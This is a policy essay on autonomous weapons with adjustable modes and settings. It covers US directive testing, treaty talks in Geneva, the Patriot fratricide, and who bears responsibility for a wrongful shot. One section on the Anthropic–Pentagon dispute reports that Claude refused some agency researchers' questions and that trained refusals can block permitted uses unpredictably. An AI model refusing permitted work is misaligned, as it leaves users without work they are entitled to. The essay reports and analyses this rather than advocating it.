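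Under the treaty, governments are expected to examine a weapon's normal use, not every possible misuse. A lawyer therefore reviews the settings that the armed forces say they will use, much as under the directive. For an adjustable weapon, it is sensible to approve it with conditions, such as allowing automatic mode only in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Somebody then has to turn each condition into a software limit or an order, because a crew will probably never read the legal opinion. Article 36 sets up no outside body to check any of this and does not require governments to publish their reviews.

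### What testers and operators must get

The directive requires testers to identify new operating states after a software change and to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. If the turret originally had one mode, three speed brackets, three confidence levels and four firing arcs, it had 36 states, and adding automatic mode would create 36 more. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much extra testing each new state needs.

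Testing each new state thoroughly takes many trials. Suppose the army wants 95 per cent confidence that the turret will fire at fewer than one in 1,000 harmless objects. Even if the turret makes no mistakes, testers need about 3,000 independent trials, because a turret with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many without an error. Repeating this for all 36 new states would take 108,000 trials. Testers can reduce the number by showing that some settings don't affect each other. The firing arc, for example, may have no influence on how the software classifies a drone. They can also use simulation, which the directive encourages, though it covers only the situations that somebody thought to model.

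Transitions between states also need testing. Doubling the number of states quadruples the table of possible transitions, from 1,296 entries to 5,184. One of the new entries might be a restart straight into automatic mode. Under the directive, changes to this table "may require" a new operational test of the whole system, which leaves the decision to officials who may be under pressure to deliver the update.

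Before fielding, the senior reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is a useful safeguard after an accident, but it also shortens the time needed to give every turret a more permissive setting.

The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The display should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. According to Hawley, the Patriot tactical director lacked this information when he ordered the launchers to ready in 2003.

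The directive omits several of the most important safeguards for adjustable settings. It does not specify a start-up mode, limit how long a weapon may stay in automatic mode, or require a second person to approve a change. The nearest thing to a default is a rule that a weapon must stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. Applied strictly, that rule would prevent a drone from hunting for targets indefinitely after losing its communications link. But the commander sets the limits, and the directive does not cap them.

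### Human judgement without a human in the loop

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he explains that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. He reads the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement as requiring an informed human decision before anyone uses force, though not necessarily just before each shot.

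Horowitz uses the Phalanx gun as an example. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. Both have exercised judgement, although neither has chosen the individual missile. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft sent to attack enemy bombers. If tests have shown that it can recognise them, the commander who authorised the mission is accountable for what it does. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because ground combat involves so many kinds of objects and situations.

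If Horowitz is right, switching to automatic mode is itself a decision to use force, or close to one. This view makes sense during a raid but is less convincing when a gun has been in automatic mode for a week, because the operator who switched it on could not have known about an aircraft that took off this morning. The directive does not specify how recent a judgement must be. Horowitz also says that Phalanx has been used safely for decades, which slightly overstates its record. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target.

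Horowitz worries that the myth discourages the armed forces from developing useful weapons. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist that any weapon should be able to pass, and he points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes. This is a good answer to officers who believe the Pentagon has banned autonomy. It also means the review adds few new standards, and its main benefit is that senior people look at the weapon before anyone uses it.

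### American policy in 2026

Several changes in 2026 pushed towards faster adoption. Under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, AI is expected to initiate more actions while humans monitor. The doctrine does not amend the directive, so it does not exempt any weapon from review, but it may change which setting staff officers consider normal.

A presidential memorandum in June set a September deadline for updating the directive. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president wanted the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI more quickly. The Pentagon seems not to have published a revised directive by late November, although it could have written one without releasing it, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide. Just Security argued in July that the 2023 definitions needed an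 update, not an overhaul. For adjustable weapons, a useful update would reconcile the main text with the flow chart and specify when a software change counts as a new mode.

The Pentagon has been reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that sets a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. An existing office for uncrewed systems will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. On 1 October, the Army ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected memorandum on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes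 it as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approval processes.

The turret in the example is a counter-drone weapon, so it might benefit from faster approval. Ukraine's experience shows why an army would not want to wait years for one. Faster approval might harm a pilot overhead if it skips tests of the new automatic states, but not if it only cuts months of paperwork.

Congress may add requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defence bill covers human supervision, the ability to terminate engagements, targeting records and a repository of incidents. The first two resemble the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but they would be harder to remove from a statute than from a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself. The records would be much more useful if they included the mode and criteria in force when each shot was fired. A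 repository of incidents might have alerted the Patriot units in Kuwait to the false tracks in Jordan before the 2003 war, if it had included near misses and people had read it.

Another provision, section 917, would authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. This could speed up testing and have it done by people who know the technology. But the organisation that wants the weapons would also judge them, which is a poor arrangement without an independent check. In early October, the National Law Review reported that only the Senate text contained this provision and that its place in the final bill was uncertain. The two chambers usually settle the annual bill in December, and they often drop provisions that only one of them supports.

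### A supplier's limit on the maximum setting

Governments normally decide how far to use a weapon's abilities. In 2026, the American supplier Anthropic went to court after trying to keep part of that decision for itself. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its general-purpose language model, Claude, since 2024. The dispute raises the question of whether a supplier can cap the settings on what it sells, although Claude is not a gun's fire-control software.

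The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In February 2026, Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

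Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He said the limit was based on knowledge of how the model fails, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

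The Pentagon answered that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations that depend on its product. A commander who has planned around a system needs to know that it will work, and a limit whose meaning the supplier may dispute during a crisis is a real danger.

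Two courts have ruled, under different laws. On 27 August, the California court found the government's actions unlawful. It concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that the law they relied on covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe the company. It added that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case concerned a 2018 law whose broader definition includes the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying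 that the question was what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

The two courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, but the courts disagree about what happened. The California court saw retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court saw a contract dispute. They also gave different weight to the same incident. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,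 which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work. The California court found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious.

The courts were also looking at two kinds of cap: a contract clause and Claude's trained tendency to refuse some requests. Anthropic could not technically enforce the clause or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so the clause was weaker than any of the software defaults described earlier. Claude's refusals can stop a use that the contract forbids, but they may also stop a permitted one, and neither side can fully predict when. A weapons buyer would reasonably regard an unpredictable refusal as a fault. A supplier that wants a dependable limit would do better to leave the function out of the product and let the buyer test that it is missing.

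Much of what Anthropic wanted overlaps with the directive. If Claude is as unreliable for this purpose as the company believes, an autonomous weapon that depended on it to select targets should fail the Pentagon's own tests. But the Pentagon can revise or waive its directive on its own, while changing the contract would have needed Anthropic's agreement. The directive is also policy and not a statute, so "all lawful uses" would still apply if the Pentagon abolished it. That is a good reason for a supplier to want the restriction in the contract, but a weaker reason to let suppliers decide such questions, since the next supplier may have no objections and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from.

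The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings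 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could impose limits that no single government could waive. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

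In 2023, the convention's expert group agreed that governments should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, as well as the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits correspond closely to the criteria and bounds of an adjustable weapon. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group had also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the instrument would be binding.

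The drafting has also dealt with changes to a weapon's parameters after activation, which may matter more for adjustable weapons than the limits themselves. Suppose a commander activates a drone for one hour in a box of 4 square kilometres, and an operator later extends this to six hours and 40 square kilometres. Multiplying time by area gives 60 times the original exposure to objects the drone might attack by mistake, although each setting may be within the weapon's approved range. A good rule would require whoever makes the change to have the authority and information needed for a new activation. It should be stricter about changes the software makes by itself. Tightening a limit or stopping the weapon should be exempt, since delay could lead to deaths.

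The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed one, and about 100 supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, emphasises Russian objections during an all-night session.

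Governments instead gave the expert group two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument and recommend its legal status. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. This is the convention's first mandate to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a binding text in 2028.

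Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments concluded the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the convention, after the convention had produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could bind many buyers of adjustable turrets and drones but would probably leave out several of the countries that make them.

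## Who answers for the setting

Even if a treaty bound every government, investigators would still have to work out who should answer for a wrongful shot. If a ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down a helicopter because its minimum target speed is set at 60 metres per second, at least four people may be involved. One designed the gun to accept such a low figure, another delivered it with that figure already entered, a third authorised automatic mode, and a fourth switched it on. Supporters of adjustable settings consider this an advantage because investigators can trace each step to a human decision, while critics object that each person can blame the others.

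### A dated choice by a named person

When a captain approves automatic mode against fast, low objects from 02:00 until dawn, anyone can check afterwards who made the decision, when, and within what limits. A sailor who approves a single shot decides in a second or two and may leave no record of the reasons. Investigators can reasonably expect more of the captain, who had hours to think and could ask for advice.

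The philosopher Wood (2026) extends this argument even to weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch, which he defends provided that the people launching them have set proper limits. His examples include an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers probably are not. A commander who instead launched it at noon during the harvest would clearly be at fault.

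Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control over the rules is what matters. An office thermostat adjusts the heating by itself all day, but the person who set it still controls the temperature. If a visitor with a medical condition falls ill in the cold, the person who set the thermostat could have prevented it but forgot to consider such visitors.

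Wood acknowledges that his argument assumes everyone involved acts in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. The thermostat is also an easy case, because the same person sets it and sits in the room.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that would make the choice explicit. It is named after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would sign one before sending out a weapon that will act too fast, or for too long, for anyone to follow. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions it can handle, the missions and limits the commander has authorised, and the records the weapon must keep. It would also separate the functions that are the manufacturer's responsibility from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

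On Devitt's account, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, knew the circumstances, could reasonably foresee the consequences and were capable of deciding. If staff officers withheld half the test results, even a genuine signature may not make the commander responsible for what the weapon did. Devitt therefore wants commanders to rehearse in simulations that run at a speed they can follow. Engineers would slow down a simulated missile raid so that a commander could examine each decision, and speed up weeks of undersea patrol to hold the commander's attention.

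The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change in ways nobody discussed beforehand. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind as a patient might. Her reply addresses changes in wishes but not in circumstances, which change at least as fast on a battlefield as in an illness.

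Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, published by the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should focus less on what an operator can do after launch and more on human judgement throughout the engagement. He wants certified operators, a planning checklist, and a rule for each type of weapon stating which level of command may release it. A division might release weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. In one of his hypothetical missions, drones circle over a supply road and may attack if they find three or more vehicles or a bulk fuel carrier. If they destroyed a civilian convoy because it met the vehicle threshold, investigators would know to start with whoever set that threshold.

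Deveraux also claims that humans are always in control of such weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. Taken literally, this means no weapon could ever be out of control, which makes the word "control" useless. He wants the Pentagon to affirm that planning a lawful attack with a trained and certified staff satisfies its requirement for appropriate human judgement. Commanders would then know what they have to do, but one who had rushed through the checklist would have a ready defence.

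### Four people who can blame one another

In the helicopter case, none of the four parties decided to endanger a helicopter, and all of them may be telling the truth about what they did. The designer can explain that the gun accepts 60 metres per second because navies want to shoot down slow drones. The manufacturer can point to a manual that tells customers to raise the figure near civilian traffic. The captain authorised automatic mode for a missile raid and assumed somebody had checked the delivered settings, and the operator obeyed an order.

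Every extra setting is another point where one person can rely on someone else. If a captain approves "automatic" on the gun with 72 operating states, 36 states remain possible, and other people's choices determine which one is in force.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow described a more troubling possibility, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths a weapon causes. This is now widely known as the responsibility gap. He argued that armies can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses targets in ways nobody could predict or control, blaming the programmer is unfair, since the programmer may have warned the army about exactly that. Blaming the commander is also unfair, because the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be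 unethical.

A common reply is that a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk, like a driver who knowingly sets out with bad brakes. This seems right, although recklessness is a lesser charge than deliberate killing, and some people will think it too lenient when a busload of civilians has died.

Sparrow's gap differs from the helicopter case, where several people made identifiable choices and the difficulty is deciding how much each should answer for. The gap is fairly small for most adjustable weapons in service because they follow fixed criteria. A gun that fires at anything closing on the ship faster than 60 metres per second is doing what people set it to do. The gap is larger if the software has learned from examples what an attack looks like, because the captain may know the setting exactly and still be unable to say which objects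 it covers.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. Elish's cases show how this can happen, but a few famous accidents cannot establish how often it does.

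### The reprimand recommended in 2003

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the Patriot tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not terminating the engagement after the launch, when it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them.

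If settings clarify responsibility, the investigators should have looked for the people who chose them. They could in principle have traced both the automatic mode and the decision to put the launchers on standby to particular officers. Yet the board proposed to punish a failure to abort in the seconds after the launch. If the interceptor averaged 1,000 metres per second and the target was 20 kilometres away, the tactical director would have had 20 seconds to realise that a missile had been launched, work out that the target was false and abort.

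This looks much like a moral crumple zone, but the label does not fit perfectly. The tactical director was running the battle, and an officer who orders launchers to ready has some duty to know what mode they are in. If US Central Command's account is correct and he meant to fire, he made a real decision on bad information. The board blamed him, but it also criticised the Army for training its crews in "rote drills".

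Devitt's conditions suggest only mild blame for the man who gave the order. He acted freely, but on Hawley's account he did not realise that his order would launch a missile, and his training had done little to help him foresee it. Others were much better placed to foresee it. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so senior officers had had eleven years to reconsider how they used it and trained the crews. One of the investigating team's lead technical specialists read the warning and told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

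The case is evidence against the idea that traceable decisions lead to fair blame. Devitt suggests that operators who cannot keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, to escape blame. Reprimanding an officer for failing to abort could have the opposite effect and teach the next crew to abort a shot at a real missile.

### Measuring what the operator contributes

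People usually judge how much control an operator had by impression. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number instead. They base it on entropy, which measures uncertainty. If an outcome Z has several possible values, each with its own probability p, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p.

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Z be whether the weapon fires at an object, and let Y be the machine's classification of the object. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the shot that remains for someone who already knows the classification. The operator's share of causal responsibility is then

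Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

In the general version, Y stands for everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose the machine recommends firing at 20 objects in every 100, and the operator never fires at any of the other 80.

| | Operator approves every recommendation | Operator rejects a quarter of them |
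|---|---|---|
| Shots per 100 objects | 20 | 15 |
| H(Z) | 0.72 bits | 0.61 bits |
| H(Z \| Y) | 0 | 0.16 bits |
| Operator's share | 0% | 27% |

The operator who approves everything has pressed the button 20 times, but anyone who knew the recommendations could have predicted every shot. If the operator instead rejects a quarter of the recommended shots, a recommendation to fire no longer determines whether the operator fires. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty in the fifth of cases where firing is recommended, or 0.16 bits averaged over all cases.

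Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do when the operator and the machine observe different features of the same object. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, and is close to 0 if the machine is more than three times as good. When they are equally good, the share is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are skilled, and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be futile, because an operator who adds little information has little influence on the outcome.

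A high share can also be a bad sign, however. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as good as the operator. The operator's share is under 10 per cent when both weigh mistakes alike, but rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when their criteria for firing differ more than tenfold. A gap that large could easily arise with the self-defence threshold. If engineers give a wrongful shot a weight of 2, with a stray drone in mind, and the operator gives it 290 because an airliner may be near, the criteria differ by a factor of 145. The operator would then often overrule the machine because somebody had chosen an unsuitable setting.

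The measure gives other odd results. An operator who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, since the machine's output would still determine the outcome. An operator who rejected a quarter of the shots at random would score the same 27 per cent as one who rejected a quarter after studying each track. The share also depends on what we count. If the 20 recommended shots come among 1,000 objects instead of 100, the share drops from 27 to 14 per cent, although the operator has done the same work.

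It also does not account for how much was at stake. If the operator rejects only one recommended shot in 200, the share is about 1 per cent, even if that shot would have hit an airliner. Because the model does not include time, consent and veto can produce the same figure, although an operator with two seconds to object has far less influence than one who must consent before the gun can fire.

For an adjustable weapon, the formula's most serious omission is the people who chose the setting. Their decisions shape Y, so the formula attributes their influence to the machine. An operator's share of 0 is therefore a reason for investigators to look further up the chain. The number could still help a navy find crews who approve everything, as long as somebody then checks whether the crews are careless or the machine is right.

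### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Douer and Meyer present their figure only as a measure of causal responsibility, which is how much a person contributed to the outcome. They distinguish this from role responsibility, meaning the duties of a job, and from legal and moral responsibility. An operator who has approved every shot for a month has a causal share of 0 but still has a duty to check each one. If he slept through his watch, the navy could punish him for neglecting that duty, whatever his causal share. An operator may also deserve no blame for a wrongful shot he greatly influenced, because the evidence on the screen would have convinced any careful person.

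Their figure is an average over many engagements, so it cannot divide responsibility for a single one. For single engagements, Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure that gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. On Hawley's account, no missile would have hit the F/A-18 if the tactical director had not given the order, or if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. N is therefore 0 for both the tactical director and whoever chose the mode, and each scores 1.

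According to Central Command's account, the tactical director would have consented to the shot anyway. The mode would have mattered only if his intention had also been different, so N is 1 and whoever chose the mode gets a score of one half. An advantage of this measure is that the scores need not add up to 1, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. Blaming the tactical director more therefore does not require blaming his superiors less.

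### The "ethical knob" in a self-driving car

In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving self-driving cars an "ethical knob". A passenger could turn it towards protecting other people or those in the car, or set it in the middle to weigh everyone equally. If the car had to either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall, its software would apply the chosen weights. The passenger, not the manufacturer, would have made the moral choice and would carry much of the responsibility for it.

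Turning the knob towards the passengers is roughly like giving a missed attack more weight than a wrongful shot in the formula for the self-defence threshold. The knob would also make that weighting explicit, whereas a gun's minimum target speed implies one that the crew may never have discussed.

The analogy fails in several ways. The car's dilemma assumes that the software can identify whom it will hit. With a gun, the main difficulty is that nobody is sure what the object is, so investigators also have to ask whether the people who chose the setting had a sensible estimate of the probability of attack. The car's passenger shares the danger, while the person who sets the gun on an uncrewed boat may be hundreds of miles away. A weapon also applies its settings to every object it tracks, whereas a car faces such a choice only in a rare accident.

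A passenger choosing whose lives a self-driving car should favour would also have much more freedom than a captain choosing a weapon's setting. If legislators allowed such a choice, the passenger might lawfully put his own family first. A captain must follow orders and rules of engagement, and the law of war does not let him treat civilian lives as worthless in order to protect his crew. Responsibility cannot pass entirely to the person at the console when superiors have decided which settings are available and trained the crew to use one of them.

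### Commanders and states

The doctrine of command responsibility gives superiors a reason to find out how their crews use the settings. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A gun cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies better to the people who set the gun than to the gun itself. Suppose an operator deliberately widens the criteria so that the gun will fire on fishing boats, and the captain learns of this and does nothing. The operator may be guilty of a war crime, and so may the captain. If the captain ordered the change, he would be directly responsible for the order. However, most wrongful shots are honest mistakes,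 so neither charge would usually succeed.

A weapon can still be under somebody's command when it is far from its operator and acts hours later. Lawyers whom Devitt quotes think it is enough for an identifiable person to direct its activities and be accountable for its behaviour. Military doctrine can be stricter. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. With an adjustable weapon, different people can end up holding these. If a captain must answer for a gun but cannot refuse the software update that changes its criteria, he is in what Douer and Meyer call a "responsibility-authority double bind". The fair remedy is to let him refuse the update or to make whoever imposed it answer for the result.

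Under the law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it owes reparation if they break international law. The victims do not have to establish which of four people caused the helicopter to fall. Governments often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655. Such payments help the families but put little pressure on the officer who will choose the next ship's settings.

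In 2019, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Deveraux treats this as support for making commanders answer for the missions they authorise. The principle rules out blaming the software but leaves governments to decide which people should answer and for what.

### What a useful record would contain

Investigators can follow a decision up the chain of command only if somebody wrote it down. The targeting records in the Senate's proposed defence bill would be a start, but an adjustable weapon needs a record of every change of setting, including those that did not lead to a shot.

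| Entry | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full setting before and after the change, with the software version | Whether "automatic" included slow aircraft |
| The time of the change and when it was due to lapse | Whether the setting outlasted the threat |
| Who ordered the change, who made it and under what authority | Whether the operator was obeying an order |
| The reason, written at the time | What threat people believed they faced |
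| What the display showed, including warnings | Whether the operator could have noticed the mistake |

The display matters most for judging operators fairly. A log of the computer's internal data might prove that an aircraft was climbing, but an operator who would have needed to open three menus to find that out should be judged differently from one who ignored it on the main screen.

Arkin's 2009 book proposed building a "responsibility advisor" into the weapon. It would remind operators of their obligations before a mission and require them to accept responsibility explicitly before the robot could use lethal force. Anyone who wanted to override one of its restrictions would have to give a reason, which the system would keep. These steps would make it harder to claim later that nobody had decided. But operators could also start accepting the prompts without reading them, and a tired operator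 could formally accept responsibility for a threshold that somebody else had chosen.

Electronic logs have a similar bias. They record the operator's name and the time of each action to the second, but probably nothing about the meeting at which engineers chose the minimum speed. An investigator who relied on them would quickly settle on the operator as the person responsible. A fair record would also include the designer's reasons for the range of settings, the maker's reasons for the default, and the crew's training.

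People also write less honestly when they expect their words to be used against them. Deveraux suggests a mishap database like the Pentagon's for aviation safety, and points out that an unintended engagement need not lead to the dismissal of a commander or operator. The American armed forces already separate confidential safety investigations of aircraft accidents from the inquiries that can lead to punishment. The same separation would suit adjustable weapons, because the next crew to use the weapon needs a frank account of what went wrong sooner than a court does.

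Even a complete record could not show whether an operator understood what was on the screen, whether a written reason was the real one, or whether another setting would have led to a better outcome. A log might show that at 21:40 a captain accepted a 2 per cent threshold because of an intelligence warning, and that the warning was genuine. People could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether he was entitled to expose strangers to that much risk to protect his crew.
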